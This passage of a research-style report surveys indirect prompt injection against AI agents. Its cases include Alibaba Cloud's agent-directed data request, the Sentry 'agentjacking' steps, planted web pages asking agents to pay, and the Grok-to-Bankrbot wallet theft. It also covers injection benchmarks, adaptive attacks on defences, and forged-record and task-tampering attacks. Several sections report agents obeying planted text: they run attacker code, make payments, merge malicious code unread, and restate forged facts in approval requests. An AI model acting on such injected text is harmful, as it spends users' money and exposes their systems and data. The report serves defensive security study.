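He repeated the requests with a separate program and the text appeared again, so an altered copy of the tool couldn't explain it. The program also checked the server's certificate, which was valid for Alibaba's own API domain, and he found no extra certificate on his Mac that would have let an intermediary read and change the traffic. The text appeared only when the request carried the exact string that the official tool uses to identify itself. When he changed that string slightly, he got ordinary errors.

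These checks came from one person's machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour, but the company later confirmed it. On 2 December, its customer service account on the social network Weibo said that frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered a risk-control policy, which blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the environment the task was running in. The company said it did this to distinguish suspicious automation from ordinary use, and that it would use the details only for security. It also said that in future it would take such measures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and that "countermeasure information will no longer ...".

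If a high rate of requests triggered the prompt, a single request shouldn't have been enough, yet the developer got the prompt from just one that carried the tool's identifier. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use may have left some trace tied to his setup. Cornelißen says the prompt came back even without access keys, so a mark on his account wouldn't explain it, but one on his IP address could. That would also explain why the other forum user saw nothing.

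About 40 minutes before the developer's trouble began, James Kettle, a researcher at the security company PortSwigger, published the same text with the same error code. A target in a private bug bounty programme had sent it to his AI testing tool. The target could belong to Alibaba or use the same protection software, but nobody has confirmed a link. Cornelißen also notes that Alibaba has issued no security advisory and hasn't confirmed that the promised change is in place.

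### Authenticated is not authorised

A valid certificate shows that the client has reached a server entitled to use the domain name, and encryption stops anyone from altering the reply in transit. This is *authentication*, which establishes who sent the message but not whether the sender has *authorisation* to tell the recipient to do something.

If the hardware shop's supplier had written the lie about the 400 tins of stain, rather than a stranger in its mailbox, the email would be genuine and so would pass every check. The supplier would still have no authority to decide what the shop buys.

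An agent can't ignore all instructions from a service, though. A cloud provider's error message might include instructions to wait a minute, name a region or install a newer version of the tool, and an agent that disregarded them would be much less useful. The provider has authority over how people use its service, but not over the files on a customer's computer. It can require information as a condition of service, but the developer has to decide whether to accept, and his request to look up some databases didn't give the agent permission to accept for him.

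The risk was known by March 2026, when Gen Agent Trust Hub's *alibabacloud-cli-guidance* (2026), an audit of a guide that teaches agents to use this tool, listed responses from Alibaba Cloud's services as a possible route for indirect prompt injection. The audit still rated the guide safe, which was defensible because almost any tool that returns text has the same weakness.

### Whether an anti-abuse measure can be an injection

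Alibaba has a problem with automated traffic. In October 2026 the research group Swarmchasers reported that agents running on Tencent's cloud had tried 2,818 times in eleven days to reach Amap, Alibaba's map service, to look up the entrances of zoos, parks and museums. When Amap's defences blocked them, some tried leaked access keys or ran code through public security scanners, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *腾讯云声明：AI智能体越狱事件属意外* (2026). Tencent called the episode accidental and said the agents were part of an evaluation of another developer's models. Nothing connects the episode to the December case, but it shows why a provider would want to know what an agent is and what it has been told to do.

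A provider may also refuse service to callers who won't identify themselves. The return address was on Alibaba's own domain, and the company acknowledged the measure within about two days.

Even so, the mechanism was indirect prompt injection, with the provider in the attacker's place. Alibaba Cloud's own documentation comes close to describing this. Its *Qoder integration guide* defines prompt injection as crafted input that manipulates a model into writing malicious code or "performing unauthorized operations". The company also sells a filter against prompts that extract "system instructions or user data". Both descriptions refer to attackers or malicious prompts, so the company could argue that they don't apply to it because its motive wasn't malicious.

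The objection to the word "attack" is fair, but motive doesn't change the risk to the developer. The agent can judge a message only by its text and apparent source. An agent that gives its operating instructions to Alibaba's security team would probably also give them to a thief who copied the message and delivered it through a trusted service.

The measure also looks poorly suited to catching abuse. A cooperative agent working for an honest customer would report its details truthfully, but an abuser could have an agent invent them, or could change the identifying string to avoid being asked.

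Alibaba already had a more open way to recognise agents. Alibaba Cloud's *AI Mode* documents an optional setting in the company's command-line tool that labels each request as coming from an agent and makes the output easier for the agent to parse. Abusers would leave the setting off, so the label can't replace abuse detection. But a provider can cap the number of requests from an account or address without asking the agent anything.

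Kettle advises people who run agents to test their harness against replies like the one he received, warning that anyone who relies on people being polite will sooner or later be hacked.

### Agentjacking

A service can also deliver instructions that it didn't write. In June 2026 Tenet Security, a company that specialises in securing AI agents, described an attack through Sentry, a service that collects crash reports from websites and apps. Tenet called it "agentjacking". Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, sets out the steps, which would look like this if the hardware shop's website used Sentry:

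1. The site's code contains a key, called a DSN, that lets a visitor's browser report a crash. Sentry documents the key as safe to publish, because it can only send reports and not read them. A stranger copies it from the page.
2. The stranger uses the key to submit an invented crash report. It includes text in the format of Sentry's own advice on how to fix an error.
3. The shop's developer asks her coding agent to fix the unresolved errors. The agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, a connector built on a common standard for giving agents access to outside services. The connector presents the stranger's text in the same layout as Sentry's template.
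4. The agent follows the "advice" and runs the stranger's code with the developer's privileges.

Publishing the key was reasonably safe while only people read the reports, because a fake crash could do little more than waste a developer's time. The risk changed when developers connected Sentry to agents that can run commands. Sentry can't easily close the channel, because anonymous visitors' browsers need it to report real crashes.

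Tenet says the agent can't tell whether a report came from a real crash or an attacker. Checking the report against the shop's code wouldn't help much, because the code that runs in visitors' browsers is public and an attacker can base the fake crash on a real line of it.

Tenet confirmed that the attack was possible against more than 100 real targets and reports an 85% success rate across popular coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the payload even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Cornelißen describes a similar failure in ARTEX, a security testing framework. ARTEX marked the output of its tools as untrustworthy, but the model still executed an injected command.

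The 85% rate is far above those in the Gray Swan competition. This may be partly because a request to fix "the unresolved errors", like the to-do file in LivePI, leaves the agent to get its task from outside text. The agent also expects to find repair steps in an error tracker.

The 85% figure is hard to compare with others because Muncaster doesn't specify which models the agents used, what counted as a success, or whether the figure is a share of targets or of attempts. He also doesn't say whether the targets' owners had agreed to the test. Tenet has a commercial interest in a high number, though how the attack works doesn't depend on that number.

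Tenet also found at least 2,388 organisations with keys that accept planted reports. An exposed key lets an attacker hijack an agent only if a developer has connected the agent to Sentry, asks it to work on the errors and lets it run commands, so 85% of 2,388 is not a sound estimate of how many organisations an attacker could hijack.

According to Tenet, web firewalls and the monitoring software on developers' computers don't stop the attack, because they have nothing malicious to detect. This is convincing for the delivery, because a genuine service is answering a legitimate query. Those tools might still detect the attacker's code later, for instance if it contacts an unfamiliar server.

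Muncaster reports no response from Sentry or from the makers of the agents. It isn't obvious which of them should act. Sentry's connector could display text from outsiders differently from Sentry's own advice, but the agents ignored warnings about untrusted data, which suggests that labels alone wouldn't be enough. The makers of the agents could require approval before an agent runs a command that came from an error report, if the harness can track where commands come from.

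### Who wrote it, who delivered it

A month later, a similar problem came to light in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing software projects. In *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, Underhill (2026) reports that text hidden in the service can cause a coding agent to access sensitive data with the developer's permissions.

| Case | Who wrote the text | Who delivered it | Why an agent might trust it |
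|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba Cloud, by its own account | Alibaba Cloud | It answered the agent's own query over a genuine connection |
| Agentjacking | Anyone with the site's public key | Sentry, through its connector | It looked like Sentry's repair advice |
| Azure DevOps | Someone able to plant hidden text | Azure DevOps | It came from a service the developer uses for work |

Knowing the true author would help a great deal against agentjacking. If the harness could reliably mark the repair advice as a stranger's, it could refuse to run any command based on it. But the December message would be correctly marked as coming from Alibaba Cloud, so the harness would still need a rule about what Alibaba Cloud may ask for. A list of approved websites wouldn't have helped either, because the data would have gone to a domain the agent needed for its work, as in Rehberger's demonstration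 of an upload to an attacker's Anthropic account.

AgentDojo puts its payloads where an outsider could plausibly write. A simulated test built this way could include a crash report in Sentry but would leave out a cloud provider's error message. The error message would be easy to add once someone had thought of the provider as a possible author. Agentjacking, the Sentry attack, would be harder to simulate faithfully because its payload relies on looking identical to Sentry's advice. If the simulated tool returned crash reports as plain text, the same payload might stand out, and the test would understate the danger.

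## Instructions planted on public websites for agents that can pay

The fake crash reports and Alibaba Cloud's message reached agents through services that developers had chosen. An attacker can also put instructions on an ordinary web page and wait for an agent to read them. In 2026, several teams searched the public web for such pages and found some that contained requests for money.

### What the scans found

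Most of the searches for planted instructions started from typical phrases. In a scan described in April 2026, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion pages a month, for wording such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had Gemini judge whether each passage fitted the page around it and then checked the results by hand. Google doesn't say how many pages were left.

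Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They also used two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 11,722 pages. The real number is probably higher, because a planted request that reads like ordinary documentation may contain none of the phrases.

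Security companies also searched their telemetry, the data that their systems collect. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages that Forcepoint found by searching for four phrases. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, presents twelve cases and a scam advertisement. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns. Zscaler doesn't explain how it found the first pages, but it traced further sites through the attacker's GitHub account.

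| Search | Pages or cases | What the text mostly sought | Requests for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No count given | Pranks, promotion in AI answers, keeping AI away | None reported |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 11,722 pages | Garbage output, protection of content, detection of bots | No such category |
| Sewani | 10 pages | A mixture, including traffic, credit and refusals | 2 |
| Unit 42 | 12 cases and an advertisement | Irrelevant output (28.6%), destruction of data (14.2%), approval by AI moderators (9.5%) | 4 |
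| Zscaler | 11 sites | Small payments, trust in a fake site | 10 |

Little of this text looks like the work of criminals. In the Common Crawl data, site operators wrote about 80% of the instructions themselves. Across all of Khodayari and colleagues' sources, 55% of the instructions were requests for garbage output, and only 13 out of 15,387 were requests for secrets. Several of Sewani's ten pages fit this pattern. One has an instruction to write a poem about corn instead of answering, and another has an instruction to credit the site's author and repeat the word "cows" in AI summaries.

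Sewani thinks shared wording across sites suggests "organized tooling", but he found the pages by searching for four phrases, so they were bound to resemble one another. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases, but this pattern could also arise if site owners copied a joke from each other.

The requests for money are more specific. Sewani found a comment in one page's source code with a PayPal link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and directions for completing the transfer. Another page contained a request for a donation through the payment company Stripe. Unit 42 reported four requests: to buy a subscription, make a donation, buy running shoes and make the same $5,000 transfer. Zscaler also lists the shoe site. Without the duplicates, the three reports describe 14 payment schemes, and Zscaler attributes ten of them to one attacker.

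The advertisement in Unit 42's report was meant to take people's money, but it first had to get past an AI ad reviewer. It sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make the reviewer approve the ad. Some were encoded, written in other languages, or assembled by a script after the page had loaded. A filter would have to catch all 24. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad reviewer in real use.

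All these scans could miss text that a site shows only to agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) compared what 4,705 popular sites sent to a browser with what they sent to programs that identified themselves as AI agents. Only four sites sent the agents text addressed to AI that they didn't send to the browser. One was a major news publisher, which sent agents text sponsored by a bank. Ordinary scans therefore probably miss little of this text on popular sites, but the result is weaker evidence about sites that scammers set up.

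### From a planted page to a payment

Zscaler's first campaign used a page that posed as documentation for a Python software library. Suppose the hardware shop's developer gives her agent a company card and asks it to fix an error in the till software. The scammer gets paid only if every link in this chain holds:

1. The agent visits the page. The scammer fills it with keywords about installing the library and fixing errors, so that it ranks high in search results.
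2. The hidden text reaches the model. The scammer places it outside the visible area of the page and in a block of structured data meant for search engines.
3. The model accepts the request. According to the text, the error comes from a missing licence, which costs $3.
4. The agent has a way to pay. The page takes cards through Stripe or about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency.
5. Nothing stops the payment, such as a spending limit, a request for the developer's approval or a bank's fraud check.

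After a cryptocurrency payment, the page displays a fake licence key, so the agent may report that it has solved the problem.

Whether planted text reaches an agent depends on how the harness prepares web pages. An agent that works only from screenshots wouldn't receive text placed off-screen, although this page also shows the payment options openly to human visitors. The $5,000 request was in a source-code comment, so it would reach only an agent that receives the page's code. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize web pages. The models followed the planted text in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text and in 1.1% when they received it as HTML. The HTML shows that text is hidden, and converting the page to plain text removes that clue.

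The amount matters most at the last step, because an owner might let an agent spend $3 without asking, but probably not $5,000. The scammer would need 1,667 payments of $3 to make $5,000, so the scheme depends on many agents visiting.

Zscaler tested the page on an agent with a browser and a payment tool, using 26 models in turn. Four models made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit, and no real money was at risk. The test therefore shows whether a model accepts the request once it has read the page and can pay, but not how many agents would find the page or how many owners allow payments without approval.

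### Four levels of evidence

Reports of these attacks often blur the difference between a planted request and a stolen payment. Four levels of evidence help to keep them apart:

1. Someone has found the text online.
2. The text has worked in a researcher's test.
3. Someone has seen an agent in ordinary use comply.
4. Someone has confirmed a loss.

| Case | Highest level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
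| Pages in Google's scan | 1 | Text only |
| Sewani's ten pages, including the $5,000 transfer | 1 | Text only |
| Unit 42's twelve cases and the scam advertisement | 1 | Text only |
| Sponsored copy that Chen and colleagues found | 1 | Text only |
| Pages that Khodayari and colleagues sampled | 2 | Models followed the text in 81 of 5,200 summary runs |
| Zscaler's $3 licence scam | 2 | 4 of 26 models paid in a sandbox |
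| Zscaler's fake cryptocurrency site | 2 | 2 of 26 models judged it legitimate |
| Transfer from Grok's wallet, May 2026 | 4 | Public transaction record |

Two earlier cases that didn't involve payments reached different levels. The AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder reached the third level because an agent in ordinary use tried to install the package before Forever Security stopped it. Alibaba Cloud's message remains at the first level because nobody has reported an agent sending the requested data.

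The second campaign Zscaler reported imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text was meant to make AI systems rank the fake site first, and didn't ask for a payment. No model accepted the fake site as real when it also had the real DeBank site to compare. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it had other sources but not the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it had no other source.

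The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, puts both campaigns at its highest level. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) reports "financial losses" and describes the harm as realised. Zscaler's account doesn't support this, since it identifies no victim and no agent outside Zscaler's test that paid. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the scam requested, and Zscaler suggests those payments came from earlier attacks.

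The OECD labels the entry's text as AI-generated and says it doesn't represent the organisation's official views. SecurityWeek's headline, *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments*, also goes further than the evidence, because it is true only of the models in Zscaler's sandbox. Zscaler added to the confusion by saying that its sandbox results demonstrated "measurable real-world impact".

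### What the trend figures count

Google repeated its scan on several versions of the archive and found that malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the underlying numbers, readers can't tell whether that was a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Malicious cases here are attempts to steal or destroy data, and Google considered most of them experiments or pranks.

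A larger figure comes from the security company Check Point, whose *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* says that indirect prompt injections "rose fivefold" in three months. The underlying count is of "longer malicious payloads", not indirect prompt injections. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of these payloads rose roughly fivefold between March and May and approached 1% of observed prompts, which implies about 0.2% in March.

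Check Point infers that many of these attempts were indirect because long payloads are more typical of attacks that arrive in documents or through agents. That is plausible, but a user can also paste a long malicious prompt directly into a chat. Changes in Check Point's customers or detection methods could also affect the count. The figure counts attempts, so it doesn't show that more attacks succeeded.

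Many planted instructions are also older than the recent attention suggests. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of their Common Crawl pages. Of the pages with a copy from a year before, 65.8% already contained planted instructions. This doesn't give a growth rate, because they didn't count pages whose owners had since removed such text.

Criminal interest seems to be growing. Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing tools to target agents this way.

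### The theft from Grok's wallet

In laboratory tests, agents have sent small amounts of real cryptocurrency to researchers posing as attackers. One theft outside the laboratory, in May 2026, is well documented. It involved Grok, the AI chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, and Bankrbot, an AI system that makes cryptocurrency transfers people request in posts.

Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. Whoever controls the account controls the wallet. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft:

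1. The attacker found that Grok's wallet held a membership token, which reportedly widened what Bankr allowed the wallet to do. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker had reportedly sent the token there.
2. The attacker posted a message in Morse code. The AI Incident Database adds that the attacker allegedly asked Grok to translate it and pass it on to Bankrbot.
3. Grok replied in public with a plain-English payment instruction that tagged Bankrbot.
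4. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker.

The original post has disappeared, so its exact wording is uncertain, but the transfer is on a public blockchain. CryptoSlate values the tokens at $155,000 to $200,000, while BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts them at about $150,000. Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds came back, which would leave a disputed remainder of roughly $30,000 to $40,000. The OECD monitor's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) also lists this case as a realised loss, and here the transaction record supports it.

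The attacker targeted Grok directly, by addressing it in a post, and Bankrbot indirectly, through Grok's reply. Checking the sender wouldn't have helped Bankrbot, because the order did come from Grok's account. Similarly, in Anthropic's vending business, the manager agent accepted forged board minutes from the shopkeeper agent. The Bankrbot attack used no planted web page, so it isn't evidence that the $3 licence scam has earned any money.

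An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok, to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another. The developers left that rule out when they rewrote the agent, and added a stronger block after the theft.

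## Training and filtering against injected text

Bankr could protect its agent from Grok by ignoring Grok's replies, because the agent didn't need them, but the hardware shop's agent has to read its suppliers' emails. Developers of agents that must read outside text train the model to disregard commands from strangers, or try to catch injected passages before the model acts on them. Both methods work much better against planted commands than against planted factual claims.

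### Teaching a model whom to obey

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank any instructions in web pages or tool results. The model trains on examples where these levels conflict and learns to follow the higher one. In one example, the owner might ask the model to restock screws while an email contains an instruction to order 400 tins of stain, and the model should order only the screws.

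Two related methods are StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ separates instructions from data with reserved markers and trains the model to follow only text in the instruction part. SecAlign shows the model two answers to the same input, one that follows the user and one that follows the injection, and trains it to prefer the first. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvSim2Real* that all three methods train on a fixed set of injections, so the model doesn't meet an attacker who adapts to it until training is over.

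Ranking the owner's instructions above the supplier's also doesn't settle whether the model should trust the supplier's price list. The model still has to identify where each passage comes from, and Ye and colleagues found that it judges this partly by how the passage sounds.

### Marking and screening what the agent reads

The harness can identify text that came from outside and mark it for the model. *Spotlighting* puts markers around each tool result and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. The *sandwich* defence repeats the user's request after each tool result, so the planted text no longer comes last in the context. Both add little overhead, but the model can still ignore the markers.

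A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads each tool result and estimates whether it contains an injection, so that the agent's model doesn't have to make that judgment alone. The harness can then delete the passage, warn the model or stop the run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes two such layers. In many of its products, the company runs "prompt injection probes" that flag tool results that appear to contain injected instructions. In Claude Code's auto mode, now the default, a further classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

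Both layers can miss the same attack, although Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat each one independently. If a payload reads like ordinary data and leads to an ordinary purchase, neither layer has much to detect.

False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed planted instructions on about one web page in 124,000. At that rate, an agent that read 1.24 million random pages would encounter about ten injections. A classifier that caught 95% of injections and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 12,400 harmless pages. An operator who had to review every flag would probably switch the classifier off.

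### The developers' own figures

The Fable 5.1 card, published in September 2026, reports results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks in its competitions. It has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, chosen because they transferred well between models. The rates below are the chance that at least one of the attempts succeeds, without Anthropic's injection-specific safeguards:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
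|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

After 15 attempts, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. Agents with tools had been the easiest to hijack in Gray Swan's earlier competition, so which settings are most vulnerable can vary. Fable 5.1's rates are also based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs.

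Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. Anthropic also released Fable 5.1's successor in November, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

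The gap between Claude and the other models is large, but the test conditions differed. Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may have included extra protection against injections. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's general classifiers against misuse. In about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs, a classifier triggered a handover to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the coding score partly reflects that model's performance. The handovers don't seem to have distorted the overall result, since attacks succeeded in 0.06% of runs with a handover and 0.07% of runs without one.

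A model tends to do worse on the benchmark if competitors have already attacked it, because some of the benchmark's attacks were made for that model. Anthropic therefore leaves such models out of the comparison. It also added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, which makes the scores hard to compare with those in earlier cards.

VentureBeat reports February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 from different tests with far more attempts. In computer use, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a reduction of only about a quarter. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

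Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that summarised Fable 5's system card, reports a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, in a test that allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Comparing Fable 5.1's 4.1% for computer use with Opus 4.6's 78.6% would exaggerate the progress, because the attacks and the number of attempts changed as well as the model.

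### Defences retested by adaptive attackers

Researchers have often tested new defences only on existing attacks, as Gray Swan's benchmark does. To examine how much such tests miss, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, released in October 2025. The defences were designed to stop prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own rules. They included spotlighting, the sandwich defence, StruQ and an open model trained with SecAlign. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve. The researchers searched for new attacks on each defence using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers, and success rates rose above 90% for most of them.

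An adaptive attack on a classifier shows why the rates rose so much. The payload has to get past the classifier and also make the model follow its instructions. The attacker submits a draft, sees which of the two stopped it, and rewrites it to look less suspicious if the classifier blocked it or to be more persuasive if the model didn't follow it.

Like the participants in Gray Swan's competition, these attackers knew more than most strangers would, so the 90% isn't an estimate of the risk to live systems. But it does show that the earlier rates were near zero more because the attacks were old than because the defences were strong.

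The main change since then is that researchers have begun to train defences against attackers that learn. OpenAI's GPT-Red is one such project, and Hashmi and colleagues describe several others. One method, RETA, trains an attacker against a fixed agent, then trains the agent on the resulting attacks. Another, ARLAS, trains both together and keeps testing the agent against earlier versions of the attacker, so that the agent still resists old attacks as it learns to resist new ones.

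Even so, a fresh search can still find attacks that work on the newest models, as Kurakin and colleagues showed with Gemini 4 Argon.

### Training an agent in a simulated web

Training an agent against an attacker that also learns requires a very large number of web pages, some altered on request. AdvSim2Real generates these pages with a *world model*, a language model that predicts what page would appear after each click. The agent is a small model with 4 billion parameters, and its tasks involve filling in forms correctly.

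The training has two stages. In the first, another model invents tasks, and the agent practises them without any attacks. If the agent solves a task in a share $p$ of its attempts, the inventor's reward, before a penalty for repetition, is

$$q(p) = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

A task scores 1 if the agent solves it half the time and 0 if the agent always or never solves it, so the tasks get harder as the agent improves.

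In the second stage, an attacking model injects one notice into a page partway through a task. To tell a successful attack from an ordinary mistake, the researchers first save a run in which the agent succeeded. They replay it up to the chosen step, insert the notice and let the agent continue. The attacker earns a reward only if the agent then fails. The agent is then trained on new attacks, old attacks and tasks without attacks.

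Hashmi and colleagues tested the agent on 150 tasks in the simulated web and also served the same pages in a real Chromium browser. They did not run the attacks in the browser:

| Tasks completed | Simulated web, before and after training | Real browser, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.9% → 81.3% | 25.6% → 44.4% (first stage only) |
| Attackers from the training | 48.1% → 57.5% | Not measured |
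| Kimi-K3, an attacker not used in training | 23.0% → 30.7% | Not measured |

The "Sim2Real" in the name therefore applies to the agent's ability to complete tasks. The browser results come from agents that had finished only the first stage and had not yet seen any attacks. All the resistance figures come from the simulated web, where a language model judged what happened.

The simulated web overstated the agent's success even on ordinary tasks. After the first stage, the agent completed 79.3% of tasks in the simulation and 44.4% in the browser. One reason is that the browser rejected malformed actions that the world model had accepted. The browser test also checked the submitted form strictly. A world model that overstates ordinary success might also overestimate or underestimate how often attacks succeed, and the experiment can't show which.

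The headline gain of 33.6% against Kimi-K3 is a relative increase, from 23.0% to 30.7%. Part of it comes from the agent getting better at forms. Kimi-K3's attacks lowered the trained agent's score by 50.6 percentage points, almost as much as the 51.9 points for the untrained agent. The trained agent kept 38% of its no-attack score and the untrained one kept 31%, which suggests a modest gain in resistance.

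The study measures only whether the agent finished its task, not whether it did what the attacker wanted. An agent that got confused and stopped would count as a failure, even if it had refused to press the forbidden button.

### Forged records

The injected notices in AdvSim2Real compete with the user's request. An attacker can instead leave the request alone and forge the information the agent uses to carry it out. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, divide what a tool returns into trusted data $D_T$, such as an email's sender, and untrusted data $D_U$, such as its body. The attacker can add text $D_A$ only to the untrusted part. If $I$ stands for the instructions and $\|$ for adding text, an ordinary injection has this effect on the model:

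$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

The model acts as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions. In agent data injection, it acts as if the text were part of the trusted data:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U))$$

Suppose the hardware shop's owner asks the agent to pay for all approved orders. A tool returns a list of order records. In each record, the shop's system fills in the item, quantity and approval, and the supplier writes a delivery note. A stranger with access to the supplier's account writes a note that imitates the end of one record and the start of another. The invented record shows 400 tins of stain, marked as approved by the owner and awaiting payment. The shop's database contains no such order, but the model treats the invented record as another order and pays for it.

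A command detector would let the note through because it contains a product, a quantity and a status, as a real order does. A check that compares the agent's action with the owner's request would also allow the payment, because the owner asked the agent to pay for approved orders. The payment would fail if ordinary code first looked up the order number in the database.

A conventional program reading the same list would read the whole note as a note, because it follows exact rules about where a record ends. A model relies on resemblance instead, and Choi and colleagues found that it often accepts imitation punctuation even after the tool has altered the characters to make them harmless. Across six models, forged records succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time in JSON, a common data format, and 33.3% to 100% in descriptions of web pages. Against the strongest agent defences they tested, forged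 data succeeded up to 50.0% of the time, compared with at most 0.7% for ordinary instruction injections.

The researchers also demonstrated the attack on real products. Browser agents often receive a web page as a list in which each button has a number. In one demonstration, a product review included a fake "Read More" entry with the same number as the real "Buy Now" button. The user had asked only for a summary of the reviews, but the agent selected that number and bought the product. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser, but failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives buttons random labels that an attacker can't predict.

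Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were vulnerable to two other versions of the attack. In one, a stranger's comment on GitHub appeared to contain a second comment from a project maintainer, whose advice the user had told the agent to follow. In the other, a pull request's description included a fake record showing that the agent had already fetched the code and found the changes harmless. The agent then merged the actual malicious code without looking at it.

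All three coding agents asked for approval before running a command, but the explanation they showed the user repeated the forged fact. A user who read that a maintainer had recommended the command would have had little reason to refuse. Claude in Chrome also asked for approval, but without specifying which button it was about to click.

Attackers need to know the format of the data, which is often easy to find out because the GitHub tools involved are open source. Random labels help only in some formats, and removing suspicious punctuation from everything the agents read made them much less useful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

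### A refund of the wrong amount

An attacker may not need to forge a record's structure. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, study *task tampering*, in which the agent does its assigned job but gets one decision wrong. In one case, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item. The user tells it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence includes a false claim that brings the refund to $1,074.99.

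Zhang and colleagues define injection by authority instead of wording, so whether a text is an injection depends on whether its source is entitled to settle the decision at hand. In a refund dispute, the buyer may describe the damage, but the order record determines the refund. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, a lie about the damage would be misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer. The user requests name the source that settles each disputed decision, so that a model can't be blamed for guessing wrong about which source has authority.

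The benchmark has 90 cases in simulated office, software and marketplace settings. For each case, the researchers wrote up to six kinds of false text that all lead to the same harm. They tested these on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. One of the defences used a language model to find and delete passages that conflicted with the user's request. The examples come from the refund dispute, and the rates are averages over all the cases and models:

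| What the text misrepresents | Example | Success, no defence | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Refund $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule | Policy adds $175 for repairs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A smaller refund will trigger a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available actions | The system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a figure | The $899.99 leaves out $175 for repairs | 12.4% | 9.5% |
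| The current facts | The authorised refund is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The filter stopped most attacks that stated a goal, because these read like commands, but it was much worse at catching false information. On the two models the researchers examined in detail, it completely removed 78–85% of the texts that stated a goal, but only 26–34% of those that misrepresented a figure or the current facts. Rewriting the attacks to evade a different detector left the same gap, so wording alone doesn't explain it.

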